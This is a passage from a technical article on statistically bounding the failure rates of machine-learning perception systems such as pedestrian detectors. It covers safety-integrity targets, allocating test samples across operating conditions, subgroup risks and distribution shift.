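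Often no such images exist, and the weights come from statistics and expert judgement. In Wiesbrock's example, three in seven pets are dogs and he supposes that one dog in three is black, so one in seven pet photos shows a black dog. With many attributes, there are too many such conditional shares to list by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks the experts only for the overall share of each attribute value and for simple functions that describe how attributes depend on each other, such as how temperature varies with the season. An algorithm then fills in the probability of every combination. He argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a guaranteed upper bound also needs limits on how wrong the guessed weights could be.

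Weights also change from place to place. Separate cell results, unlike a single overall result, let the team recalculate the failure rate for a new place without labeling new images. Suppose a car maker wants to sell the detector from the lighting example in a northern country, where in winter 40% of encounters happen in daylight, 15% at dusk, 30% on lit roads at night and 15% on unlit ones. The same four cell rates give an overall failure rate of 2.45%, about twice the original figure. The calculation assumes that the mix of inputs inside each cell stays the same, for example, that unlit roads in January are as difficult for the detector as the unlit roads in the test.

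## How low a failure rate each cell must meet

The sample sizes so far are based on an assumed failure-rate limit, such as 1%. For a safety function, the limit depends on how much harm people will tolerate, how often the system meets the situation in a cell, and how often a miss leads to an accident. Safety targets are usually set per hour of operation or per kilometre, while a test measures failures per input, so the units must be converted before the two can be compared.

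### From harm per hour to misses per encounter

For a cell c, let H<sub>c</sub> be the tolerable number of collisions per driving hour. Let λ<sub>c</sub> be the number of encounters per hour in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, and s<sub>c</sub> the chance that a miss ends in a collision because the other safeguards fail too. Collisions in the cell then occur at the rate λ<sub>c</sub>θ<sub>c</sub>s<sub>c</sub>, and the cell meets its target if

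$$\theta_c \le p_c=\frac{H_c}{\lambda_c\,s_c}.$$

The next table shows this calculation for the pedestrian detector on unlit roads at night, in a car whose driver can still brake. The team divides the conditions into the four lighting cells and allows each cell a quarter of the tolerable collisions.

| Step | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable collisions due to missed pedestrians | 10<sup>−7</sup> | collisions per driving hour |
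| Quarter for unlit night (H<sub>c</sub>) | 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | collisions per driving hour |
| Critical encounters in all lighting | 10<sup>−3</sup> | encounters per driving hour |
| 5% of them on unlit roads at night (λ<sub>c</sub>) | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | encounters per driving hour |
| Driver fails to brake after a miss (s<sub>c</sub>) | 0.1 | collisions per miss |
| Limit: 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × 0.1) | 0.005 | misses per encounter |

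Hours and collisions cancel, which leaves a limit of 0.5%. At 95% confidence, that takes 598 encounters without a miss.

The numbers are invented, apart from the 10% chance that the driver fails. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, assumes in its guidance that an operator of a well-designed industrial plant fails to act correctly in one of ten demands. It accepts one in a hundred at best, and only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. These figures may not apply to a driver at night, and drivers tend to overlook the same dark coats that cameras miss. The formula therefore needs the chance that the driver fails *given that* the detector has already missed the pedestrian. If this chance is 50% instead of 10%, the limit drops to 0.1% and the test needs 2,995 encounters. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a technical report on machinery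 and process plants, derives targets from similar factors, including exposure, the rate of demands and the chance of avoiding harm, and covers their logical independence.

The encounter rate needs evidence as well. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) analyses a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and has to stop for stationary objects. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If traffic data show less than one object per 100 km, the system may fail to brake for at most one object in 1,000, because 0.01 objects per km × 0.001 collisions per object = 0.00001 collisions per km. Both factors are statistical bounds, so their risks of error add up. For 95% confidence overall, a team could allow a 1% risk of error for the traffic data and 4% for the detector. The detector would then need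 3,218 inputs without a miss, instead of the 2,995 needed at 5%.

Converting this limit into one per image again depends on how misses cluster in time. In a braking scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker, which stores earlier detections, loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each miss had a 5% chance and the misses were independent, 14 in a row would practically never happen. If the detector finds a particular car either in every image or in none, the chance of 14 in a row is 5%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid having to know which case is closer to the truth. The chance of missing an object in every image cannot exceed the chance of missing it in any one of them, so a team can apply the limit to a single image per encounter, taken at a distance from which the automated car can still stop.

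### Integrity levels and other standards

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the maximum failure rate for each level. Each maximum is also the lower end of the band for the level below. The last column shows how many inputs must be tested without a failure to support the upper end of each per-demand band at 95% confidence.

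| Level | Failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Inputs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 2,995 |
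| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 29,956 |

A function counts as low demand if it has to act no more than once a year. With one critical encounter per 1,000 hours, a private car driven 400 hours a year has 0.4 demands a year, but a taxi driven 4,000 hours has four. The same detector can therefore fall under either column. Passing the test is not enough to reach the level because, as HSE explains, the standard also covers fault tolerance, self-diagnosis and how engineers develop the software.

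Converting the per-hour limits into a number of images requires an encounter rate. Testing a limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> failures per hour directly would take 30 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 3,400 years for one car. For a driverless taxi with one critical encounter per 1,000 hours, the same limit allows one miss in 10,000 encounters. A test of 29,956 encounters without a miss would support that rate.

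Comparisons of accuracy with integrity levels often skip this step. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the tolerable hazard rates in railway standards, and gives this gap as the reason railways do not yet use AI for such functions. Goldman and Tsotsos compare the roughly 1% error rate of the best image classifiers with 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per driving hour for road vehicles, 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight hour for aircraft and 10<sup>−9</sup> for each key aircraft component. The gap is real, but accuracy per image and failures per hour have different units. In the worked example, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians would cause 10<sup>−6</sup> collisions per hour, which is ten times the target of 10<sup>−7</sup>. Comparing 1% directly with the target would give a factor of 100,000.

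Standards written for automated driving leave more of the calculation to the developer. ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera in fog. According to Vaicenavicius and colleagues, developers have to show that the expected harm per kilometre or hour stays below a threshold set in advance. The threshold applies to the whole vehicle, so developers must derive any limit for a cell themselves. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) reports that ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, contains no quantitative requirements tied to integrity levels. Kläs and colleagues reported in 2022 that the standardisation work for ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, included assurance cases. An assurance case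 is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

Kläs and colleagues name two ways to set the tolerable level of harm. Minimum endogenous mortality limits the risk that a technology may add to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. A positive risk balance requires the system to cause less harm than the people it replaces, which means measuring how well those people perform. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses several measures of driver performance. Detection distance does not work for obstacles that appear suddenly, and reaction time requires knowing when the obstacle appeared. The human error probability, or errors per task, is the closest counterpart to a detector's miss rate per encounter.

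### Dividing an overall limit among cells

If the other safeguards work equally well in every cell, the target in the worked example allows an overall miss rate of p = 10<sup>−7</sup>/(10<sup>−3</sup> × 0.1) = 0.1%. The team can choose any cell limits p<sub>c</sub> whose weighted sum Σ w<sub>c</sub>p<sub>c</sub> equals p. It could give every cell an equal share of the tolerable collisions, or the same limit of 0.1%. These two choices need almost exactly the same total number of inputs, and other choices need fewer.

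To find the cheapest division, write L for ln(1/α), which is about 3 at 95% confidence. A cell with n<sub>c</sub> inputs and no failures has an upper bound of about L/n<sub>c</sub>, so the inputs must satisfy

$$\sum_c w_c\,\frac{L}{n_c}=p.$$

One more input in cell c lowers the left side by about Lw<sub>c</sub>/n<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup>. As with Neyman allocation, the best plan makes this gain the same in every cell, so n<sub>c</sub> is proportional to √w<sub>c</sub>. Putting this back into the condition gives

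$$n_c=\frac{L}{p}\,\sqrt{w_c}\,\sum_j\sqrt{w_j},\qquad N=\sum_c n_c=\frac{L}{p}\Big(\sum_c\sqrt{w_c}\Big)^2.$$

For the four lighting cells, the square of the sum is 3.11, so the plan with the fewest inputs needs about 3.11 times as many as a single bound on the overall rate. The table gives each cell's limit and exact number of inputs.

| Cell | Weight | Equal shares of harm | Same limit | Square-root rule |
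|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 0.036%: 8,387 | 0.1%: 2,995 | 0.068%: 4,420 |
| Dusk | 10% | 0.25%: 1,197 | 0.1%: 2,995 | 0.18%: 1,670 |
| Lit night | 15% | 0.17%: 1,796 | 0.1%: 2,995 | 0.15%: 2,045 |
| Unlit night | 5% | 0.5%: 598 | 0.1%: 2,995 | 0.25%: 1,181 |
| Total inputs | | 11,978 | 11,980 | 9,316 |

If the K cells are equally frequent, every weight is 1/K and the square roots of the weights add up to √K, the largest sum possible for K cells. Equal frequencies therefore require the most inputs under this rule, a total of KL/p, which is K times the number for one overall bound. If the 16 combinations of lighting and weather were equally common, separate bounds would take 16 × 2,995 = 47,920 inputs, while a joint bound on the overall rate would take 2,995 inputs spread evenly over the cells.

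Separate bounds require more samples for the same reason that Wright's sum is conservative, because they allow for a lucky sample in every cell at once. Together, the K separate bounds allow for 3K expected failures that did not appear, while one overall bound allows for only three.

These totals assume that the team fixes the cell limits before the test and accepts the detector only if every cell passes, so each cell can use the full 5% risk. A team that reports four separate bounds and adds them up has to divide the risk by four, which raises L from 3.00 to 4.38 and requires 46% more inputs in every cell. If the safeguards differ between cells, λ<sub>c</sub>s<sub>c</sub> replaces the weight, so a cell in which drivers fail four times as often gets twice as many inputs.

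### When an average is not enough

The square-root rule gives the rarest cells the loosest limits. In the example, the detector may miss pedestrians almost four times as often per encounter on unlit roads as in daylight. The expected number of collisions stays within the target, but someone who walks home along an unlit road every night bears more of the risk. Deciding whether that is acceptable takes more than statistics, and in some cases it is a matter of law.

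Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that has to detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million (10<sup>−8</sup>). It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10<sup>−10</sup> and people with dark skin at 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. If both groups are equally common, the average is 1.005 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which roughly meets the limit, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted rate and 200 times the rate for people with light skin. Wiesbrock argues that this conflicts with Article 3 of the German constitution, which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of race, and that the limit must hold for each group separately.

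The average miss rate can meet the limit while a small group's rate far exceeds it. If a group makes up 2% of encounters and the system never misses anyone else, the group's miss rate can be 50 times the limit before the average exceeds it. A team also cannot use the square-root rule to divide an overall limit between groups of people, because the smallest group would get the weakest protection.

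Each group then forms a cell with its own operational distribution. Demonstrating a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> takes about 300 million inputs without a miss for each group, or 600 million for both. This K-fold increase in inputs is unavoidable here because the requirement is a separate limit for every group.

### Published test-size calculations

The limit on a test's failure rate can change quickly when the calculation includes more than the test. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a stop-sign recogniser may miss 0.2% of signs without a warning, so it needs fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. They first allow for the car leaving the conditions the test covered, for example by crossing from Germany into France, and assume the recogniser always fails there. If this applies to 0.05% of uses, the limit for the test drops to 0.15%. They then add a monitor that warns the car about doubtful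 results. It catches 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a catch rate of at least 30% and raises the limit to 0.21%. Using satellite positioning to detect that the car has left Germany raises it further, to 0.25%.

Wrong labels have a larger effect. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and every wrong label could hide a miss, the team must subtract 0.1 percentage points from each of these limits. Without the other adjustments, misses in 100,000 images must then stay below 64 instead of 149. Kläs and colleagues use 99.99% confidence for both the miss rate and the monitor's catch rate. Both bounds must hold for the argument to work, so the combined risk of error can be 0.02% instead of 0.01%.

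Peleska and colleagues studied obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. They allow 10<sup>−7</sup> undetected obstacles per hour, the upper end of SIL 3, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. Their design has three modules, each with two channels that use different methods, one of them a neural network. They assume that the network misses an obstacle in 5% of processing cycles, which railway experts considered plausible, and conclude that the whole system meets the target at up to 120 km/h.

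Such a high miss rate is acceptable only because the channels are supposed to fail independently. If each of the six channels independently missed 5% of obstacles, all six would miss the same obstacle about 1.6 times in 100 million. Supporting a 5% limit for one channel takes 59 inputs without a miss, but testing the joint rate directly would take about 190 million.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images it would take to show directly that an automated car drives more safely than a person. The estimate starts from the 2019 death rate in German traffic, 4.0 per billion kilometres.

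| Step | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between images that count as separate | 10 m | 1 m |
| Images per fatal accident | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Factor for a test without a failure | 2.99 (95% confidence) | 9.21 (99.99%) |
| How much safer than a human driver | 10 times | 100 times |
| Perception's share of the tolerable risk | 1/2 | 1/10 |
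| Images needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

The worst case requires about 15,000 times as many images as the best case, and the confidence level accounts for only a factor of three. Most of the rest comes from assumptions that Gottschalk and colleagues call ad hoc, such as how much safer than people the public expects a machine to be. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of images by a factor of about 100. Even in the best case, labelling the images would cost 1.16 trillion euros at Germany's 2019 minimum wage, a third of the country's economic output that year.

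The pedestrian example has a similarly strict target of 10<sup>−7</sup> collisions per hour, or one in 500 million km at 50 km/h. It needs fewer than 10,000 inputs, mainly because it counts only critical encounters. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, each represents 50,000 km of driving, or five million images taken ten metres apart. This shortcut is valid only if the other images contain no danger. Gottschalk and colleagues refused to assume that, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that looked harmless to people. The example also relies on the driver to prevent nine out of ten collisions after a miss.

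## Variation in failure rate inside a cell

In the "night and rain" cell, a pedestrian crossing near the car under a street lamp is easy to detect, and one in a dark coat at 60 metres is much harder. If the team draws 299 test images independently and at random from the cell, the resulting bound is valid for the cell's average failure rate, however much the difficulty varies. The same test gives a much weaker bound on the failure rate in any one part of the cell.

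### The bound on the average holds

Divide the cell into parts. Part j holds a share s<sub>j</sub> of the cell's operational inputs and has the failure rate θ<sub>j</sub>. A random draw lands in part j with probability s<sub>j</sub> and then fails with probability θ<sub>j</sub>, so its overall chance of failing is

$$\theta_c=\sum_j s_j\,\theta_j.$$

Each draw could land in any part of the cell, so every draw has the same chance of failure, the average rate θ<sub>c</sub>. The draws are also independent, so the number of failures among n inputs follows the binomial distribution with rate θ<sub>c</sub>, as it would if all parts were equally difficult.

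Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of the pedestrians in 90% of the cell and 8.2% in the remaining 10%. Its average miss rate is 0.18% + 0.82% = 1%, so it passes a 299-image test 4.95% of the time, the same as a detector that misses 1% everywhere.

The binomial bound does not require every image to be equally difficult. It can apply even to a frozen network, which is the most extreme case of unequal difficulty because it either always or never fails on a given image. Variation in difficulty adds scatter to the results only when the draws are related, for example when fifty images come from one street.

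### Fixed quotas inside a cell

The team may prefer to fix the mix in advance. In the example, it could take exactly 270 images from the easy part and 30 from the difficult part. The images then have different failure probabilities, so the number of failures is no longer binomial. The zero-failure bound still holds if the quotas match each part's share of the cell.

As with proportional allocation across cells, the chance of a test without failures is then at most (1 − θ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, because for a given average, the product of the images' chances of success is largest when they are all equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). In the example, it is 0.998<sup>270</sup> × 0.918<sup>30</sup> = 4.5%, compared with 4.9% for 300 random draws. The gain can be larger when the variation is extreme. If 1% of the cell always fails and the rest never does, 300 random draws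 include no images from the failing part 4.9% of the time, but a quota of three images from that part always finds a failure.

Tests that allow some failures need more care, because unequal failure rates can make a pass more likely. Suppose ten inputs have an average failure rate of 10%. If all ten have that rate, the chance of at most one failure is 74%. If one always fails and the other nine never do, there is always exactly one failure, so the chance is 100%.

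*Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) restates a 1956 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that shows when this can happen. Equal failure rates give the highest chance of passing whenever the expected number of failures exceeds the allowed number by at least one. A 95% test easily meets this condition. For the plan with 628 images and two allowed misses, the expected number of misses at the 1% limit is 6.3.

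In *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, Mattner and Tasto (2014) worked out exactly how variation in failure rate affects the Clopper–Pearson bound. At any confidence level of 75% or more, the upper bound needs a correction only if all inputs but one fail. Even without the correction, the confidence of a nominal 95% bound stays above 94.87%. The correction does not matter for safety tests, because no team would accept a detector that fails on 298 of 299 images. Mattner and Tasto also list several papers that wrongly claimed the bound is always valid, and trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Hoeffding.

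### What the bound leaves open for parts of the cell

The average limits each part only loosely. If a part has share s and failure rate θ<sub>s</sub>, it contributes sθ<sub>s</sub> to the cell's rate, and the other parts cannot contribute less than zero. If U is the cell's upper bound, then

$$s\,\theta_s\le\theta_c\le U,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_s\le \frac{U}{s}.$$

The next table applies this to a cell with U = 1%. It also shows how many failure-free images the team needs to get a 1% limit for the part, depending on where it draws them.

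| Share of the cell | Limit on the part's failure rate | Images drawn from the whole cell | Images drawn from the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 598 | 299 |
| 25% | 4% | 1,197 | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 2,995 | 299 |
| 1% | 100% | 29,956 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 100% | 149,786 | 299 |

A 1% bound on the cell's average failure rate does not limit the failure rate in a part that makes up 1% of the cell, because the detector could fail on every image in that part and still average 1%. Suppose the detector misses every wheelchair user on rainy nights, and wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the pedestrians in the cell. The chance that 299 random images include none of them is 0.998<sup>299</sup>, or 55%. The detector then passes, as it should, since its average failure rate of 0.2% is well below 1%. The team needs 1,497 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one wheelchair user.

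If the team has recorded who is in each image, it can get a slightly better bound by using only the images from the part. A 300-image test contains about three images from a part with a 1% share. If all three are successes, the upper bound on the part's failure rate is 63%, which is still useless for a safety claim.

One strength of the limit U/s is that it holds for all parts at once, including those nobody has thought of. It needs no correction for their number because it follows from a single statement about the average. With 1,197 images and no failures, the team can claim a 1% limit for every part that holds at least a quarter of the cell. Testing four predefined quarters separately takes 1,196 images and covers only those four.

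The team can also fix the tolerable failure rate and calculate how large a part must be for the bound to cover it. If the team tolerates a 5% failure rate in any part and U is 1%, the bound covers every part with a share of 20% or more. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes a similar certificate for a model's average loss, a graded measure of error. The error of that estimate also grows in proportion to one over the share of the worst part, which the paper conjectures is a fundamental difficulty.

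If all of a cell's failures lie in a part with share s and failure rate θ<sub>s</sub>, the chance that n random images from the cell include no failures is (1 − sθ<sub>s</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. This chance stays at or above 5% until θ<sub>s</sub> exceeds U/s, so when a test finds no failures, no method can set an upper limit below U/s for an arbitrary part and keep its 95% guarantee.

A related result concerns prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown value with a stated probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that, without assumptions about the data, useful intervals cannot guarantee this probability in every subgroup above a given share of the population. They can guarantee it for a sufficiently limited list of subgroups. A test team can likewise name the parts of the cell that matter and sample each of them.

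### A subgroup with 2.6 times the risk

Hospital data show how an average can differ from its parts. Bedside monitors in intensive care raise alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous heart rhythm, and most of these alarms are false. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, trained a neural network on a public set of 5,037 such alarms that experts had checked, 71% of them false. Their system silences an alarm if the network's estimated probability that it is genuine falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the silenced alarms would be genuine, and they also tried a limit of 10%.

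The guarantee covers silenced alarms as a whole. Syed and Yasaei then compared alarms with all signals available to the 6% of the evaluation data that lacked a usable pulse signal.

| Limit | Genuine among silenced alarms, all signals | Genuine among silenced alarms, no pulse signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) | 16 of 213 (7.5%) | 2.6 |
| 10% | 684 of 9,777 (7.0%) | 53 of 453 (11.7%) | 1.7 |

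They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, and the overall rate stayed within the limit every time. Without a pulse signal, the rate exceeded the 5% limit for two seeds and the 10% limit for all three.

The formula U/s allows for this. Alarms without a pulse signal make up 6% of the evaluation data but only 213 of the 6,346 silenced alarms in the first row, or 3.4%. Since 5% divided by 3.4% is more than 100%, the guarantee set no limit on this subgroup's failure rate. One possible cause is that the network's probabilities were less accurate for these alarms, with an average calibration error of 0.147 compared with 0.082 for alarms with all signals, so the same threshold can carry a higher risk.

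The evidence for the exact ratio is weaker than the counts suggest, because the same alarms recur across the three seeds and the interval for the subgroup's rate on the worst seed runs from 3.8% to 18.1%. However, the subgroup did worse in all six combinations of seed and limit. The figures count only alarms that the system silenced, so they do not show that a genuine alarm without a pulse signal is more likely to be silenced.

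Syed and Yasaei judge that a separate certificate for such a small group would not be worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. With a correction for their 59 candidate thresholds, a 5% limit requires 138 silenced alarms, none of them genuine. Their calibration sample of 1,555 alarms would contain only about 94 without a pulse signal, silenced or not. They note that never silencing alarms in this group would have little downside, and call this a policy decision rather than a statistical one.

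*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same trade-off in medical classifiers that return a set of possible diagnoses. The standard method ensures that the set contains the correct diagnosis for, say, 90% of patients on average. On hospital records it met its target overall but fell short for several clinically important groups. Calibrating each group separately leaves some groups with so few patients that their thresholds become unstable. Zhong and colleagues instead calibrate for each patient using data from others whose scores behave similarly. In their experiments this narrowed the gaps between groups, but the finite-sample guarantee still holds only on average.

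### When the mix changes after testing

The average failure rate also depends on how common each part of the cell is. Suppose a team tests the detector on rainy summer nights, when 10% of pedestrians wear dark clothing. The detector misses 3% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, for an average of 0.39%. It has a 77% chance of passing a plan that allows up to five misses in 1,049 images, which supports a 1% limit. In winter, 60% of pedestrians wear dark clothing, and the average rises to 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 1.84%. The bound was correct for the summer, but the same network now fails at almost twice the limit.

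A team that only updates its cell weights will not notice this change, because "night and rain" may make up the same share of traffic in both seasons.

If the team can limit how far the mix will shift, it can still use the old bound. Let P be the frequencies inside the cell during the test and P′ the frequencies afterwards, and suppose that no input becomes more than ρ times as common. Then

$$\theta'_c=\sum_{x\in c}F(x)\,P'(x)\le\rho\sum_{x\in c}F(x)\,P(x)\le\rho\,U.$$

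Dark clothing became six times as common in the example, so the summer bound of 1% supports only a 6% bound in winter. The limit U/s is a special case of this formula, because restricting the cell to a part with share s is a shift that removes the rest of the cell and makes everything in the part 1/s times as common.

If the team has recorded the property that changed, Wiesbrock proposes re-weighting the old results by the new shares. This works only if the test included images from every part that matters in the new setting, and Wiesbrock points out that the team must recalculate the significance levels. Re-weighting can greatly reduce precision. The summer test contains about 105 images with dark clothing, and these now determine most of the result. The 1,049 summer images therefore estimate the winter rate only about as precisely as 180 random winter images would.

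### Homogeneous and uniform cells

If every part of a cell had the same failure rate, the cell's bound would apply to each part and would still hold after the mix of parts changed. Testers have therefore long tried to define cells whose members behave alike, although they disagree about how much this matters.

In conventional software testing, the assumption is called the uniformity hypothesis. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states it formally as the hypothesis that if a program passes one test from a subset, it passes all of them. Wiesbrock and Großmann illustrate it with a car's braking system and four speed ranges. If the hypothesis holds, tests at 35 and 72 km/h give the same result because both speeds lie in the 30 to 80 km/h range, so one test per range is enough.

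Hamlet and Taylor call a subdomain homogeneous if all its inputs succeed or all fail. They show that a homogeneous partition always exists in theory. The tester groups inputs by the program's output and the output the specification requires, so the program is either right on every input in a group or wrong on every one. But the tester can't know that the failing groups are empty without having already proved the program correct. For a pedestrian detector, the homogeneous partition has two cells, detected and missed, and sorting an image into one of them means running the detector and checking the result.

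Overlapping cells can be homogeneous in this sense only if they agree wherever they overlap, as Hamlet and Taylor also note. Among the 720 pairwise cells, "night and rain" shares images with "distant and half hidden", so the detector would have to succeed on every image in both cells or fail on every one. "Daylight and rain" also overlaps with "distant and half hidden", so it would need the same outcome. If all combinations of attribute values can occur, such overlaps connect all 720 cells, and the detector would have to succeed on every image in the domain or fail on every one. Likewise, if each cell is supposed to have one failure rate throughout, that rate would have to be the same across the entire domain.

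Hamlet and Taylor doubted that homogeneity was worth pursuing. They simulated programs with 25 subdomains, most of which rarely failed while a few failed almost always. They compared one test in each subdomain with 25 random tests by the chance of finding at least one failure. When they raised the lowest failure rate in the bad subdomains from 80% to 99%, random testing remained 90–93% as effective as partition testing. Making both kinds of subdomain more homogeneous helped partition testing somewhat, and the effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing fell from 99% to 85%. In another model, less homogeneous subdomains reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

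The location of the failures had a much larger effect. In one simulation, most subdomains were hidden, so random inputs hardly ever reached them. When the hidden subdomains failed on 1% of their inputs, partition testing found a failure 18% of the time, compared with about 0.025% for random testing. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing has an advantage only when it samples more in regions where failures are likely. A few subdomains with very high failure rates are more useful to a tester than many nearly homogeneous ones with ordinary rates.

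Their measure is the chance of finding a failure, which doesn't show that failures are rare. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues later criticised this measure themselves in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), because a method that readily finds unimportant faults can score well on it and still leave the program less reliable than a method that finds fewer but more serious ones. The binomial proof shows that a bound on the cell's average failure rate holds whether or not the cell is homogeneous. Homogeneity does matter if a team wants to apply that bound to wheelchair users alone or to next winter.

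Wiesbrock adapts the uniformity hypothesis to machine learning. His rule is to keep refining the partition until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell. The system either fails or succeeds on each image, so the rule makes sense only for groups of images that the tester can describe. A cell is uniform if no property that the tester can describe helps to predict failure.

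It is hard to say when to stop dividing cells. Wiesbrock and Großmann divide people's height into four ranges and ask why not five, six or ten, for example by splitting 1.65–1.80 metres at 1.72. Wiesbrock admits that it is hardly possible to define such a refinement systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as is practical.

### Why a few failures cannot confirm uniformity

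Test data rarely help to decide whether a cell is uniform. Suppose a team splits "night and rain" into two equally common halves, near and far, and tests the same number of images from each. If both halves have the same failure rate, each failure is equally likely to come from either half. Five failures all fall in the same half with probability 2/32, or 6.25%, so even the most uneven split is not significant at the 5% level. The team needs at least six failures before any split can count as evidence against uniformity, so the failure-free test it hopes for cannot provide such evidence.

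Reliably detecting a real difference takes many more misses. The table shows how many misses the team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the halves at the 5% significance level, and how many images that requires if the average failure rate is 0.5%.

| Failure rate in the worse half, relative to the other | Misses needed | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 | 1,800 |
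| 3 times | 30 | 6,000 |
| 2 times | about 70 | about 14,000 |

Bounding the failure rate of both halves directly often takes fewer images than finding out whether they differ. Two separate zero-failure tests with a 1% limit take 598 images in total, and a plan that allows up to five misses in each half takes 2,098. A small part of the cell named in advance is an exception. If it holds 10% of the cell and the failure rate is uniform, the chance that the cell's only two misses both come from it is 1%.

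Some methods refine the cells as evidence comes in. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) starts from categories that the tester believes to be equivalent. When a new test contradicts this belief, the tester either cuts a value range in two, which may not resolve the contradiction, or adds an attribute chosen to separate the new case from the old ones, which always does. The result agrees with every test so far and helps the tester find what the detector handles poorly. It does not show that the new cells are uniform, since the tester can always find an attribute that separates the failures already seen. Hamlet and Taylor similarly argue that, in conventional testing, one can blame any field failure on the definition of the subdomain, because some finer division would have separated the failing input from the successful ones.

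Refinement also takes many more images, because each new cell needs as many as the old one. Splitting "night and rain" by all eight remaining attributes gives 65,536 cells and requires 19.6 million images, before any correction for judging so many cells at once. Even the smallest of these cells can contain wheelchair users, whom none of the ten attributes describes.

### Correcting for variation with distance

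A team can sometimes model the variation inside a cell instead of dividing the cell further. Cleaveland and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each distance bin and correct for the change in that rate between the bin's near and far ends. The correction is needed because the interval covers only the bin's average rate, but a car approaching an obstacle passes through every distance in the bin.

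The correction has three steps.

1. They fit a logistic regression to all the data. This is an S-shaped curve that estimates the probability of detection at each distance.
2. For each bin, they take the difference δ between the highest and lowest points of the curve inside the bin.
3. They subtract δ from the lower end of the bin's confidence interval and add it to the upper end.

The average detection rate in a bin lies between the bin's lowest and highest rates. If these two differ by at most δ, the rate at every distance in the bin is within δ of the average. The widened interval therefore contains the rates at all distances in the bin whenever the original interval contains the average. The proof assumes that the true rates vary no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory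 to future work.

The first test of the correction used a simulated detector with a known detection rate, which falls with distance along a logistic curve and is 50% at 35 metres. The rate drops from 62% to 50% between 30 and 35 metres, so δ for that bin is 12 points. A bin from 25 to 45 metres has a δ of 46 points. The simulated car started 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and a program used the intervals to calculate a range for the probability of stopping in time. This range contained the measured probability at every bin width with the correction, but only at very narrow widths without it. The corrected ranges were wide for large bins, and 70% of the correction would still have been enough.

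In the experiments with YOLO11, the images used to compute the intervals came from approaches at 6 m/s, while the braking tests started at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary car. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of a collision, based on the crashes in those tests, was 62% to 70%. The corrected range contained this whole interval at every bin width.

Cleaveland and colleagues also tried the logistic regression alone, with its own confidence intervals. On the simulated detector, this worked almost as well as knowing the true rates, because the true rates followed a logistic curve. With YOLO11, it gave wrong results for narrow bins. The intervals account for uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, but not for the possibility that the true rates follow some other shape.

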